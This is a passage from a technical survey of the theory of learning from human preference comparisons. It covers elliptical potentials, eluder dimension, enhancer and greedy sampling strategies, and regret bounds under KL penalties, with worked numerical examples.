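which researchers call the elliptical potential, because the pairs with equal uncertainty form an ellipse. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has made 99 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature only. The uncertainty is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature only. One comparison of the second kind reduces the latter figure to 0.71.

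If two candidate rewards have a total squared disagreement of s² on the past comparisons, including a small term for λ, they disagree on the new pair by at most u(z) × s, where u(z) is the potential. So when the potential is small, a reward that fits the old data must also be nearly right on the new pair.

It can't stay large for long. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u(z)², and the determinant can grow only so fast when the feature differences have length at most 1. After T comparisons,

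Σ log( 1 + uₜ² ) ≤ d log( 1 + T/(λd) ).

If the potential stayed above some fixed level, the left side would grow in proportion to T, whereas the right side grows only logarithmically. A lemma that Xiong and colleagues use bounds the number of times the potential can exceed a given level. With 100 features and λ = 1, it can exceed 0.5 at most about 2,300 times, however long training lasts.

The eluder dimension extends this count to other function classes. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define it using sequences of inputs in which a function's values on earlier inputs leave its value on the next one uncertain. An input is independent of earlier ones at scale s if two candidate functions have squared differences that sum to at most s² on the earlier inputs, yet differ by at least s on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the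 longest sequence in which every input is independent of its predecessors at some common scale s ≥ ε. For functions linear in d features, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Other classes can have a much larger eluder dimension. Suppose there are a million responses and a million candidate rewards, each of which is high for a different response and low for all the others. Log N is only about 14, but the eluder dimension is about a million, because learning that one response has a low reward rules out only one candidate. This is why online guarantees depend on the eluder dimension as well as on log N.

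Ye and colleagues work with policies instead of single pairs. For policies π¹ and π² in round t, their uncertainty ratio is the largest value, over all candidates P, of

Γₜ(π¹, π²) = | E[ P(π¹≻π²) − P̂(π¹≻π²) ] | / √( λ + Σ E[ (P − P̂)² ] ),

where P̂ is the fitted preference function and the sum runs over the policy pairs of earlier rounds. The numerator is the disagreement about a new match-up, and the denominator is the disagreement on the old ones. Their eluder coefficient, D, is the largest total that min(1, Γₜ²) can reach over T rounds, whichever policies the learner uses.

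### Online Iterative GSHF

The online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues for Bradley-Terry preferences repeats four steps:

1. Fit a linear reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Make the main policy π¹ the Gibbs policy of that reward.
3. Make the enhancer π² the policy whose average features are most uncertain relative to those of π¹, among all policies π′ for which β KL(π′‖π¹) ≤ b × u(π′, π¹).
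4. Draw m prompts, sample a response from each policy for every prompt, and collect the labels.

Here u(π′, π¹) is the elliptical potential of the difference between the two policies' average features, and b is the width of the confidence region, as in the offline algorithm. The condition in step 3 lets the enhancer move away from the main policy only as far as the extra information justifies.

The condition never excludes the true optimum π*, except with small probability. For any prompt, the formula for the shortfall from the offline analysis gives

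J(π*) − J(π¹) = E_π*[ r* − r̂ ] + E_π¹[ r̂ − r* ] − β KL(π*‖π¹).

The first two terms together are at most b × u(π*, π¹), and the left side can't be negative, so β KL(π*‖π¹) is at most b × u(π*, π¹) too. That is exactly the condition in step 3. Since the enhancer is the most uncertain policy that meets it,

J(π*) − J(π¹) ≤ b × u(π*, π¹) ≤ b × u(π², π¹).

The learner has access to both policies on the right but not to π*. Comparing their responses also reduces the uncertainty for this pair, and the determinant argument implies that this uncertainty can't stay large in every round.

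Xiong and colleagues set m = d/(γ²ε²) and run somewhat more than d log d rounds. With high probability, at least one of the main policies then has a gap of order ε. The total number of comparisons is about

d²/(γ²ε²),

up to constants and logarithms, with γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B)) and B as in the offline bound. The learner needs no initial dataset.

A developer who already has a diverse dataset can use a simpler version that replaces the enhancer with π0 or another fixed reference policy. The guarantee then has an extra term that depends on how well the old and new comparisons together cover the difference between π* and the reference policy. If the old dataset is about as large as the new one, as it was for LLaMA 2, this term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of new comparisons.

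### Why one round must succeed

The algorithm of Ye and colleagues for general preferences follows the same pattern. It fits a preference function P̂, and the main policy π¹ is the equilibrium of the game that uses P̂ in place of P*. The enhancer π² maximises Γₜ(π¹, π²) over all policies. By the guarantee in an earlier section, if each round uses m = 18 T log(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons, at least one of the T main policies has a gap of at most ε, where T is 2D rounded up to an integer.

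The proof starts with a bound on past error. Under maximum likelihood estimation, the mean squared difference between P̂ and P* on a round's comparisons is at most log(2TN/δ)/m with high probability.

The next step shows that the main policy's gap is no larger than the error in a single win rate. Let π′ be the opponent that does best against π¹ under the true preferences. Since π¹ is the equilibrium of the fitted game, it scores at least 1/2 there against every opponent, including π′. The KL penalties are the same in the fitted and true games, so they cancel:

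1/2 − J(π¹, π′) ≤ P̂(π¹≻π′) − P*(π¹≻π′).

The right side is at most Γₜ(π¹, π′) times the square root of the past error, again with a small term for λ. The learner can't compute π′ without knowing P*. But the enhancer π² has the largest ratio of any opponent, so the bound still holds with Γₜ(π¹, π²) in place of Γₜ(π¹, π′). Without an enhancer, the comparisons might never test the true best opponent.

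It remains to show that the enhancer's ratio is small in some round. The values of min(1, Γₜ²) add up to at most D over the T rounds, and T is at least 2D, so their average is at most 1/2, and Γₜ² must be at most 1/2 in some round. The gap in that round is at most a constant times the square root of the past error, and the formula for m makes this bound equal to ε.

The argument doesn't identify the successful round, hence the need for a validation set.

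### What 14.8 million comparisons means

With T = 20, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 738,000 comparisons per round and 14.8 million in total, roughly ten times the number that the LLaMA 2 team collected during its iterations. The error on past pairs is typically about half a percentage point. The successful policy has a penalised win rate of at least 40% against any opponent, compared with 50% for the equilibrium.

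Like the earlier examples, this is a worst-case bound, not a forecast. Some of the total comes from the proof, which allows for a separate sampling error in each round, making the total proportional to T². Xiong and colleagues pool the rounds in their linear analysis and get a total proportional to T.

The figure could also be too low for a real model, because T = 20 is enough only if D is at most 10, a value assumed for the example rather than measured on a network. If D were 100, T would be 200 and the total would be about 1.6 billion.

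### The cost of a wide reward range

Much of the size of the bound for Bradley-Terry preferences comes from γ, the slope of the sigmoid at a reward gap of B, because comparisons in which one response is almost always preferred carry little information.

Suppose a learner wants to know whether a response's reward is 5 or 6 higher than its opponent's. The win rates are 99.3% and 99.8%, so almost every label will be the same in either case. Against a stronger opponent, with a reward 5 higher than the first opponent's, the lead would be 0 or 1, and the win rates would be 50% and 73%. Measured by KL divergence, a comparison with the stronger opponent gives about 49 times as much information.

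| Largest reward gap | Win rate at that gap | 1/γ | 1/γ² | Gap to the 7th power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 490 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 | 78,125 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 485 million | 10 million |

For 100 features and ε = 0.1, d²/(γ²ε²) is 26 million at B = 1 and 23 billion at B = 5. Part of this increase is an artefact of the analysis. Labels in a lopsided comparison nearly always agree, so they are less noisy, and with enough data the number of labels needed to estimate the reward gap grows like 1/γ rather than 1/γ². This growth is still exponential in the gap.

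Large reward gaps between responses are common in practice. A careful judge will almost always prefer a correct answer to a factual question over a wrong one, which under Bradley-Terry requires a large difference in reward.

### An earlier reduction from preferences to rewards

The same slope appears in the 2023 paper by Wang, Liu and Jin, who asked whether learning from comparisons is fundamentally harder than learning from rewards. Their analysis has no KL penalty and covers problems with several steps. For preferences that come from a reward, they place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface gives the algorithm an estimated reward for each response and queries the judge only when necessary.

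The interface keeps a fixed baseline response and a set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for a new response, the interface checks how much the reward difference between that response and the baseline varies across the set. If the difference is nearly the same for every function, the interface returns it as the reward. Otherwise, it has the judge compare the two responses many times, converts the new response's share of wins into a reward difference, and removes the functions that no longer fit the labels.

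The eluder dimension, E, limits how often the interface must query the judge. If the learning algorithm tolerates reward errors of size g, the number of queries is about E²/(α²g²), where α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. This number does not grow with the number of responses the algorithm tries. Wang, Liu and Jin conclude that standard methods can handle preference feedback with little extra difficulty, at least in theory.

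The repeated comparisons make the interface hard to use with human labelers. With E = 10, g = 0.1 and α = 0.2, each query needs about 100,000 independent labels for one pair of responses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The baseline also comes from a random policy, so good responses will usually beat it by a wide margin, where the slope is smallest.

They also prove that the learner must know how rewards turn into probabilities. To adapt their example, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90.3% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the rewards for A, B and C are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different increasing function from reward differences to probabilities fits the same data with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A policy that always answers B has an average reward of 0 under both models. A policy that answers A 61% of the time and C otherwise averages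 −0.024 under Bradley-Terry and +0.005 under the alternative, so the models disagree about which policy is better. More comparisons can't show which model is right, because both fit the judge's probabilities exactly. The policies' win rates, however, follow directly from the three probabilities.

Wang, Liu and Jin conjectured that a local measure of the slope could replace the worst case and reduce the exponential cost.

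### Keeping the opponent competitive

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential factor by keeping the opponent, the policy that writes the second response, close in quality to the policy they are training. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, fixes the opponent for a number of rounds, trains a better policy against it, and then makes that policy the new opponent. The exploration bonus is the predicted win rate against the opponent instead of a predicted reward.

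The method relies on an inequality between rewards and win rates. Let R be the width of the reward range and y* the best response. If a response y leads the opponent's response y′ by no more than 1 in reward, then

r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20R × [ P(y*≻y′) − P(y≻y′) ].

A small gap in win rate then implies a small gap in reward, with a factor that grows only linearly in R. The condition fails at first, because π0 may be far worse than the best response. But even a weak opponent is enough to make some progress. If the best response beats the opponent nearly always, a policy that almost matches its win rate must also beat the opponent well over half the time, which puts it ahead by a fixed amount of reward. After about R changes of opponent, the opponent is good enough for the inequality to apply. The total number of comparisons is about

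d R⁷ log(N/δ)/ε².

The last column of the table above shows R⁷. Ignoring constants and the other factors, R⁷ is larger than 1/γ² when the range R is between about 1.8 and 6.6. It is smaller for narrower ranges, where both numbers are modest, and for wider ranges, where the gap grows with R. The theorem therefore helps most when preferences are very one-sided, the case Chen and colleagues had in mind.

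The theorem also has restrictive assumptions. The win probability must be linear in d known features of the pair, which a linear reward passed through a sigmoid generally isn't, although an appendix extends the result to other classes. It measures success by reward alone and requires the KL weight β to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, so it doesn't cover a developer who keeps β at 0.1.

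Li and Yan prove that a weak fixed opponent can greatly slow learning. In their second example, two good responses have rewards of R and R − 2, and a bad one has 0. The better of the two good responses would win 88% of direct comparisons with the other. But π0 almost always produces the bad response, and both good responses beat the bad one nearly every time, so comparisons with π0 hardly distinguish them. If π0 is sufficiently unlikely to produce either good response, an optimistic learner that uses π0 as the opponent can remain suboptimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with R.

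Their remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to measure optimism relative to the current policy. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses, regret then grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with other factors polynomial in the problem's parameters. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. However, one of those factors is the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for language models, so the result does not yet apply to them.

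An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support to the diagnosis. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO in rounds, drawing either both responses from the latest policy or one from it and one from π0. After the third round, the model trained with both responses from the latest policy beat π0 in 91.2% of comparisons, and the other model beat it in 89.4%. When π0 supplied one of the responses, the distribution of rewards changed little between the second and third rounds.

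### Learning win rates directly

The theorem of Ye and colleagues does not involve the reward range. It measures success in penalised win rates, so the proof does not have to convert an error in probability into an error in reward. An error of one percentage point in the win rate counts the same whether the true rate is 50% or 99%.

The reward range B can still enter the bound through the eluder coefficient. When Bradley-Terry holds with a linear reward, Ye and colleagues bound the uncertainty ratio by 1 + exp(B) times the elliptical potential. This factor is 3.7 at B = 1 and 149 at B = 5, and the eluder coefficient uses its square. As before, the factor arises because a candidate can fit many lopsided comparisons and still be badly wrong about a close one. These are upper bounds, so the true coefficient may be smaller. If win probabilities are linear in the features of the pair, as Chen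 and colleagues assume, the factor disappears.

Learning P* directly therefore avoids the exponential dependence only if the class of preference functions is easy to explore. It also changes the target from the Gibbs policy to the equilibrium.

Wang, Liu and Jin had already studied general preferences without a KL penalty and shown that a learner can find a von Neumann winner by treating the problem as a game between two copies of itself. If preferences depend only on the final outcome, each copy can run a standard algorithm for changing rewards, with the label y as one copy's reward and 1 − y as the other's. If preferences depend on everything the learner did, they use an optimistic algorithm that needs about E log N/ε² samples to learn the preferences.

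### What the algorithms take for granted

In every round, these algorithms use the oracle described earlier to compute the exact Gibbs policy or equilibrium. The enhancer's step is harder still. For general preferences, it requires searching over all policies and, for each one, over all candidate preference functions. Xiong and colleagues call estimating the uncertainty of a general neural network an open problem.

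Practical methods approximate this uncertainty. One heuristic trains several reward models and uses their disagreement as the estimate. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply the elliptical formula to features from the language model itself. They average the last layer's activations over the tokens of a response and project the result to fewer dimensions. Their theory requires a confidence width that grows exponentially with the size of the reward, so in practice they use one based on the median uncertainty of past comparisons. The resulting bonus still favours unexplored directions, but the theorem no longer determines its size.

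Companies have used simpler substitutes. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different points in training, and the LLaMA 2 team also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are.

Another common substitute for the enhancer is best-of-n sampling. The main policy generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the judge compares it with an ordinary response from the main policy. Ye and colleagues use n = 4 in their experiments and pick the winner through a knockout tournament judged by a preference model. When preferences are cyclic, the winner of such a tournament can depend on how the responses are paired.

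Best-of-n stays close to the main policy. If there are no ties, the probability of a response that ranks above a share q of the main policy's responses increases by a factor of n qⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

KL(best-of-n‖π¹) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

and ties only make the divergence smaller. The value is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64, far below the divergences above 25 that PPO can produce.

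This loosely satisfies the enhancer's distance condition, but best-of-n selects for estimated quality, not uncertainty. If the reward model has little uncertainty about which kind of response is best, best-of-n will keep choosing that kind. A large n also makes the labels predictable. If the judge always preferred the response with the higher estimated reward, the best of 4 would beat an independent response 80% of the time, and the best of 64 would beat it 98% of the time.

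Best-of-n also cannot find responses that the main policy almost never writes, because it raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most n. In the example at the start of this section, best-of-n with n = 4 would raise the probability of the good response from 1 in 10,000 to at most 4 in 10,000. The proofs for the enhancer therefore do not apply to best-of-n.

Later analyses by Wu and colleagues and by Wang, Hong and Wang avoid computing the enhancer. They prove that, with a KL penalty, it can be enough to sample from the policy that is optimal for the current estimate, although their bounds include a factor exponential in 1/β.

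## Why the KL penalty makes simple sampling efficient

A greedy learner always uses the policy that is best under its current estimate, with no bonus for exploration. In an ordinary bandit, this can fail completely. Suppose a greedy gambler tries two slot machines once each, winning on the worse one and losing on the better one. The better machine's average is now zero and the other's stays above zero, so the gambler never tries the better machine again.

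With the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response that π0 can generate, however wrong the current estimate is, so the learner never stops collecting data on any of them. The penalty also makes small estimation errors much less harmful.

### Small errors cost little

With rewards, a policy π falls short of the optimum π* by exactly β KL(π‖π*), as the proof of the Gibbs formula showed. Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and the optimum gives A probability p. The learner misjudges the difference in reward between them by δ and uses the Gibbs policy π̂ of its estimate. The error shifts the log-odds of A by δ/β. For a small shift, the KL divergence is about p(1 − p)/2 times the square of the shift, so

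J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ p(1 − p) δ² / (2β).

Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, π0 gives both the same probability, and β = 1. The optimal policy then chooses A with probability p = 0.73. Overestimating the reward difference by 0.2 lowers the KL-regularized objective by 0.0037, while overestimating it by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0010, about a quarter as much.

With the KL penalty, the value lost is quadratic in the estimation error. If the learner misjudges the value of moving probability from B to A by δ, the amount of probability it wrongly moves is also proportional to δ, and the loss scales with the product of the two. Without the penalty, the learner moves all the probability as soon as the estimated order of A and B changes. If A is better by slightly less than δ, an error of δ can make the learner choose B every time, which loses almost δ in value.

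Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the penalised cost never exceeds δ²/(8β), even for large errors.

| Error δ | Largest cost without a penalty | Bound at β = 1 | Bound at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0000125 | 0.000125 |

The quadratic bound improves on the linear one only when the error is small relative to β, and at δ = 8β it is no better. This fits the lower bound for numerical rewards, where the fast 1/ε rate applies only when ε is below β.

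With more than two responses, the variance of the error takes the place of p(1 − p)δ². *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, by Wang and colleagues, contains a proof that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) Var[ r̂(a) − r*(a) ],

where a comes from π′, the Gibbs policy of some reward between r̂ and r*. An error that is the same for every response has zero variance and costs nothing. This suits Bradley-Terry, where comparisons cannot reveal such a constant. Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser version, with the mean square in place of the variance, and credit it to the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues.

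### From √T to log T

Suppose the learner's error δ after t comparisons is about 1/√t. If the regret in each round equals the error, total regret after T rounds is about 2√T, or roughly 200 after 10,000 rounds. If the regret in each round is at most δ²/8, as it is when β = 1, total regret is at most about (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)/8. This bound grows like log T and is about 1.2 after 10,000 rounds.

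Zhao and colleagues were the first to use this effect. Their 2024 paper derived sample counts proportional to 1/ε, and their 2025 paper obtained logarithmic regret when the feedback is a numerical rating. The 2025 algorithm still relies on optimism. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward and uses the Gibbs policy of the total. As Wang and colleagues restate it, the regret is of order

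(d/β) log(NT/δ),

where d is the eluder dimension, N is the number of candidates and δ is now the allowed probability of failure.

The bonus is there because the error shrinks only on responses the learner tries. A loss that is quadratic in the error doesn't help if the learner never gathers data on the responses that matter.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues proved that the learner can drop the bonus. Their algorithm starts with π0 as the main policy and repeats three steps:

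1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the main policy and one from π0, and collect the label.
2. Fit a reward or a preference function to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Make the main policy the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward or, for general preferences, the equilibrium of the fitted game.

"Greedy" refers to the third step. The main policy remains random, because the best penalised policy is random.

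The method works because, as described earlier, the likelihood ratio π(a)/π0(a) of any candidate optimum lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1. At β = 1, if the optimal policy gives a response once in 100 samples on average, π0 must give it at least once in 272. So sampling from π0 in every round provides data on all the responses that matter, including those an opponent might use, and replaces the enhancer, which had to search for informative opponents.

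For both preference models, the theorems bound the regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

exp(1/β) d log(NT/δ).

This was the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences. The earlier guarantee of Ye and colleagues corresponds to regret of order √T. In linear models, d also grows like log T, so the bound becomes (log T)².

The regret counts only the main policy, although half the responses come from π0. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, an even π0 and β = 1, π0 falls short of the optimum by 0.12. Over 10,000 rounds, its responses would add about 1,200 to the regret, and the amount grows in proportion to T. This would matter for a company that collected preferences from its users, since half the answers they saw would come from the untrained model, but not if paid labellers read the comparisons and users saw only the final model.

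### The proof for the game

The reward argument doesn't apply directly to the game, because a response's win rate depends on the opponent. Let π̂ be the main policy and π̃ the true best response to it. The main policy's gap is 1/2 − J(π̂, π̃).

Wu and colleagues first hold the opponent fixed at π̃. Some policy scores at least 1/2 against π̃, since the true equilibrium does. The gap is therefore at most the difference between the best possible score against π̃ and the score of π̂. With a fixed opponent this is an ordinary reward problem, in which a response's reward is its true win rate against π̃. The main policy is the Gibbs policy for slightly different rewards, the fitted win rates against π̂. The quadratic bound then gives

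gap ≤ (1/β) E[ ( P̂(a≻π̂) − P*(a≻π̃) )² ].

The two win rates differ partly because P̂ is not P*, and partly because the opponents differ. The policy π̂ is the best response to itself under P̂, and π̃ is the best response to π̂ under P*, so the two policies are close if P̂ is close to P*. Both differences therefore shrink with the estimation error, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of the squared errors over all rounds. Several times, the proof changes the policy it averages over, and each change multiplies the bound by a likelihood ratio.

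Wang and colleagues found a shorter proof with fewer replacements. It starts from an exact identity,

gap = β KL(π̂‖π̃),

which is the shortfall formula applied to the opponent. An opponent who copies π̂ ties with it, and the identity measures how much the opponent gains by switching to π̃. In the fitted game, switching gains nothing. Any true gain must therefore come from errors in P̂, and it is at most the size of those errors times the distance between π̂ and π̃. By the identity, that distance is small when the gap is small. Write G for the gap and E for the root-mean-square error of P̂ on pairs with one response from π̂ and one from π0. The argument then gives

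G ≤ E √( (2/β) exp(1/β) G ), and so G ≤ (2/β) exp(1/β) E².

The algorithm samples exactly these pairs, so the error in the bound is the error that its data reduce.

### Simulations with six responses

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on small artificial problems. Each prompt was a random vector of five numbers, with six fixed responses and β set to 1. For Bradley-Terry preferences, they compared greedy sampling with an algorithm that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward. For general preferences, computing the enhancer was too difficult, so they chose the second response by a tournament among samples from the main policy.

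Averaged over five runs, regret grew at a similar rate for all the methods and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. These tests are mild because exp(1/β) is only about 20 at β = 1/3 and the learner has only six responses to search.

### The exponential price

In the theorems, dropping optimism worsens the bound by a factor of exp(1/β), but the detailed proofs contain higher powers of this factor. The factor is exp(2/β)/β for Bradley-Terry, and the largest term for general preferences is exp(9/β)/β³. The table leaves out the powers of β.

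| β | exp(1/β) | exp(2/β) | exp(9/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10³⁹ |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁷⁸ |

At β = 0.1 the general-preference bound is useless for any dataset that people could collect, even though it grows only logarithmically with T.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example suggests that greedy sampling can't always avoid it. Suppose the learner considers two candidate reward functions. The true one assigns reward 1 to a special response and 0 to all others, while the other assigns 0 to every response. Suppose also that π0 produces the special response with probability exp(−1/β), or about once in 22,026 samples at β = 0.1.

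Both candidates fit the data equally well until the special response appears in a comparison. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of the false candidate, its main policy stays at π0. With two samples per round, it then needs about 11,000 rounds on average to see the special response once. Its shortfall is about 0.07 per round, so the wait adds about 760 to the regret. At β = 0.05, the wait would add about 8.4 million. An optimistic learner would act on the first candidate immediately and write the special response half the time.

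The example also shows why regret grows no faster than exponentially in 1/β. If the special response were much rarer under π0, it would take longer to sample, but the optimal policy would hardly use it, so each round of waiting would add less regret. However rare the response is, the expected regret from waiting is at most about β exp(1/β)/2, or about 1,100 at β = 0.1.

### Removing the eluder dimension

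The bound on the likelihood ratio also means that the probabilities any two candidate optimal policies assign to a response differ by at most a factor of exp(2/β), so a new policy cannot suddenly concentrate on responses that all earlier policies rarely sampled. The eluder dimension measures how often such shifts can happen, and Wang and colleagues show that the guarantee for greedy sampling doesn't depend on it.

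Their proof is short. Take numerical ratings, where the cost in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error under π′. That error is at most exp(2/β) times the error under any earlier policy, and therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average over all t − 1 earlier rounds. The fit keeps the total error over those rounds below a constant times log(NT/δ). The cost in round t is thus at most of order

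exp(2/β) log(NT/δ) / ( β(t − 1) ),

and summing over rounds gives

Regret(T) ≤ constant × (1/β) exp(2/β) log T log(NT/δ).

The same bound holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons. For general preferences, the factor is exp(3/β), or about 10¹³ at β = 0.1. A version of the bound that keeps the eluder dimension reduces the factor to exp(1/β), compared with exp(9/β) in the original proof. The theorems assume a finite set of responses, each with nonzero probability under π0, but the number of responses doesn't appear in the bounds.

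The improvement is largest for classes that are hard to explore, such as the earlier example with an eluder dimension of about a million. When the penalty is strong, greedy sampling avoids the dependence on that dimension.

Optimistic sampling has the opposite strengths. Wang and colleagues analyse versions for both preference models, and their regret is of order

min( d/β, √(dT) ),

up to logarithmic factors. For general preferences, the learner draws the first response from the main policy and then picks the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. This bound has no exponential factor, but it depends on d, and the learner has to find the most uncertain response.

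Which bound is smaller depends on β. If d is a million, T is a billion and the constants are equal, the greedy bound is smaller when β is above about 0.19 for Bradley-Terry and about 0.28 for general preferences, and the optimistic bound is smaller below those values.

Wang and colleagues found the same change in a simulation with three prompts, three responses and five candidate rewards. They ran both methods for 5,000 rounds with numerical ratings and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic method under strong and moderate penalties. When the penalty was weak, greedy sampling sometimes settled on a poor response, and the optimistic method had lower regret.

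This differs from the earlier simulations, where optimism was slightly better at β = 1. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the theoretical multiplier for optimism with ratings would be about 15 in the three-response problem at δ = 0.05. A bonus that large makes a learner explore long after it needs to.

### Penalties other than KL

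The exponential factor comes from the likelihood ratio, but the quadratic loss doesn't depend on that ratio. Lee and colleagues separate the two effects in the bilinear preference model, where the unknown is a matrix Θ. They allow any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature is at least a positive constant c when distance between policies is measured by the total difference in their probabilities. For KL, c is 1. The chi-squared penalty and Tsallis entropy also qualify. Tsallis entropy can produce policies that give some responses zero probability, so their likelihood ratio to π0 has no positive lower bound.

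For the sigmoid link, their theorem implies that the equilibrium of the fitted game satisfies

gap ≤ ( 1/(8βc) + 1/4 ) × E‖(Θ − Θ̂)φ‖²,

where φ is the feature vector of a response from the main policy. The proof has the same structure as the short one above. The opponent's gain is at most the estimation error times the distance between the two policies, plus a smaller term, and strong convexity keeps that distance small when the gap is small. Nothing in it requires the Gibbs formula.

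A regret bound also needs data that reduce the error in Θ. For this, Lee and colleagues assume that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction of the feature space. They measure coverage by C, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ. In each round, the greedy learner compares a response from the main policy with one from the exploration policy. Up to constants, its regret is at most

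min( d⁴ (log T)² / (βcκC), d² √T log T / √(κC) ),

where d is now the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible scores. The bound has no exponential factor in 1/β, and as the penalty vanishes it becomes the usual √T.

This efficiency depends on the coverage assumption. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, C is at most 1/d, so the first term contains at least d⁵/β. With 100 features and β = 0.1, that is 100 billion. Lee and colleagues argue that developers already get diverse responses by using several models or varying the sampling temperature. But if good responses are rare and have unusual features, a policy that covers those features may be as hard to find as the responses themselves.

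They also analyse a simpler method that explores for a fixed number of rounds, fits the preferences once and keeps the resulting policy. If exploration lasts T₀ rounds, it adds about T₀ to the regret, and each later round adds about 1/(βT₀), because the regret is quadratic in the estimation error. The total, T₀ + T/(βT₀), is smallest when T₀ is √(T/β), and then grows like √T. If the regret were linear in the error, the best total would grow like T^(2/3). The full bound depends on the rank of Θ and on C, and any separate dependence on the number of features is only logarithmic. The method's regret grows faster than the greedy algorithm's log T, but it updates the policy only once, whereas the greedy algorithm updates it after every comparison.

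### Counting only the top-ranked response

Regularised regret requires the learner to get every probability right, but some uses of a reward model need only the best response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies what he calls temperature-zero regret, the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted model ranks first. If response A's true reward is 1 higher than response B's and the learner estimates the difference as 0.9, the temperature-zero regret is zero because the learner still ranks A first. The regularised regret at β = 1 is about 0.001 because the probabilities are slightly wrong.

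Kang proves that under Bradley-Terry preferences, the expected temperature-zero regret of greedy learning stays below a constant however long training lasts, when both responses come from the current policy. The proof assumes that for every candidate reward and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed amount. A fitted reward can then rank the wrong response first only if its error exceeds a fixed amount. The probability of such an error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the sum of these probabilities over training is finite, which bounds the regret.

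The constant can still be enormous. It depends on how much the current policy can differ from π0, and for rewards between 0 and 1 it can contain a factor as large as exp(8/β), about 10³⁵ at β = 0.1.

The margin is also hard to justify for text. Changing a comma or replacing a word with a synonym often produces an answer that is just as good, and then no response is best by a fixed amount. Kang defends the assumption as limited to differences people can notice, but the theorem requires the margin over every other response π0 can generate, including near-copies of the best one.

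His simulation reuses the setting with six responses. He searched through random problems for one whose best response led by at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts, and the 47th was the first to qualify. Over 50 runs at each of three values of β between 1/3 and 1, the temperature-zero regret per round fell to almost zero before round 100. The fitted class included a reward that ties all six responses, so the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly.

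The result is most relevant when a developer uses the reward model to rank candidate answers, and less relevant when a model samples its answers from the trained policy. Choosing the top-ranked response also removes the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward.

### Regret without the penalty

A policy can have zero regularised regret and still lose most of its comparisons with some opponent, as the regularised equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle did at β = 1. That equilibrium falls short by 0.11 in every round when judged by wins alone, so its unpenalised regret grows linearly with T.

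A very small β reduces this shortfall but loses the fast rate. For example, if β is 1/√T, the optimistic bound becomes √(dT). Lee and colleagues point to the same transition in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which covers games with several steps.

The unpenalised game is harder for a greedy learner because opponents incur no penalty for exploiting small mistakes. In the earlier cycle, but now with an even π0, the equilibrium gives each response one third of the time. Suppose an estimation error makes the learner answer A five percentage points too often and B five points too rarely. Without a penalty, an opponent can always answer C and win 53% of the time, a gain of 0.03. With β = 1, the gap is only 0.008. If the mistake shrinks to one percentage point, these figures fall to 0.006 and 0.0003. The gap is proportional to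 the size of the mistake without the penalty, but to its square with the penalty.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, shows that slow growth is still possible without a penalty, but only with a different algorithm and a different measure. The learner controls one player in a game with a finite table of payoffs. In each round it sees the opponent's action and a noisy payoff. Its Nash regret is

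T v − E[ r₁ + … + r_T ],

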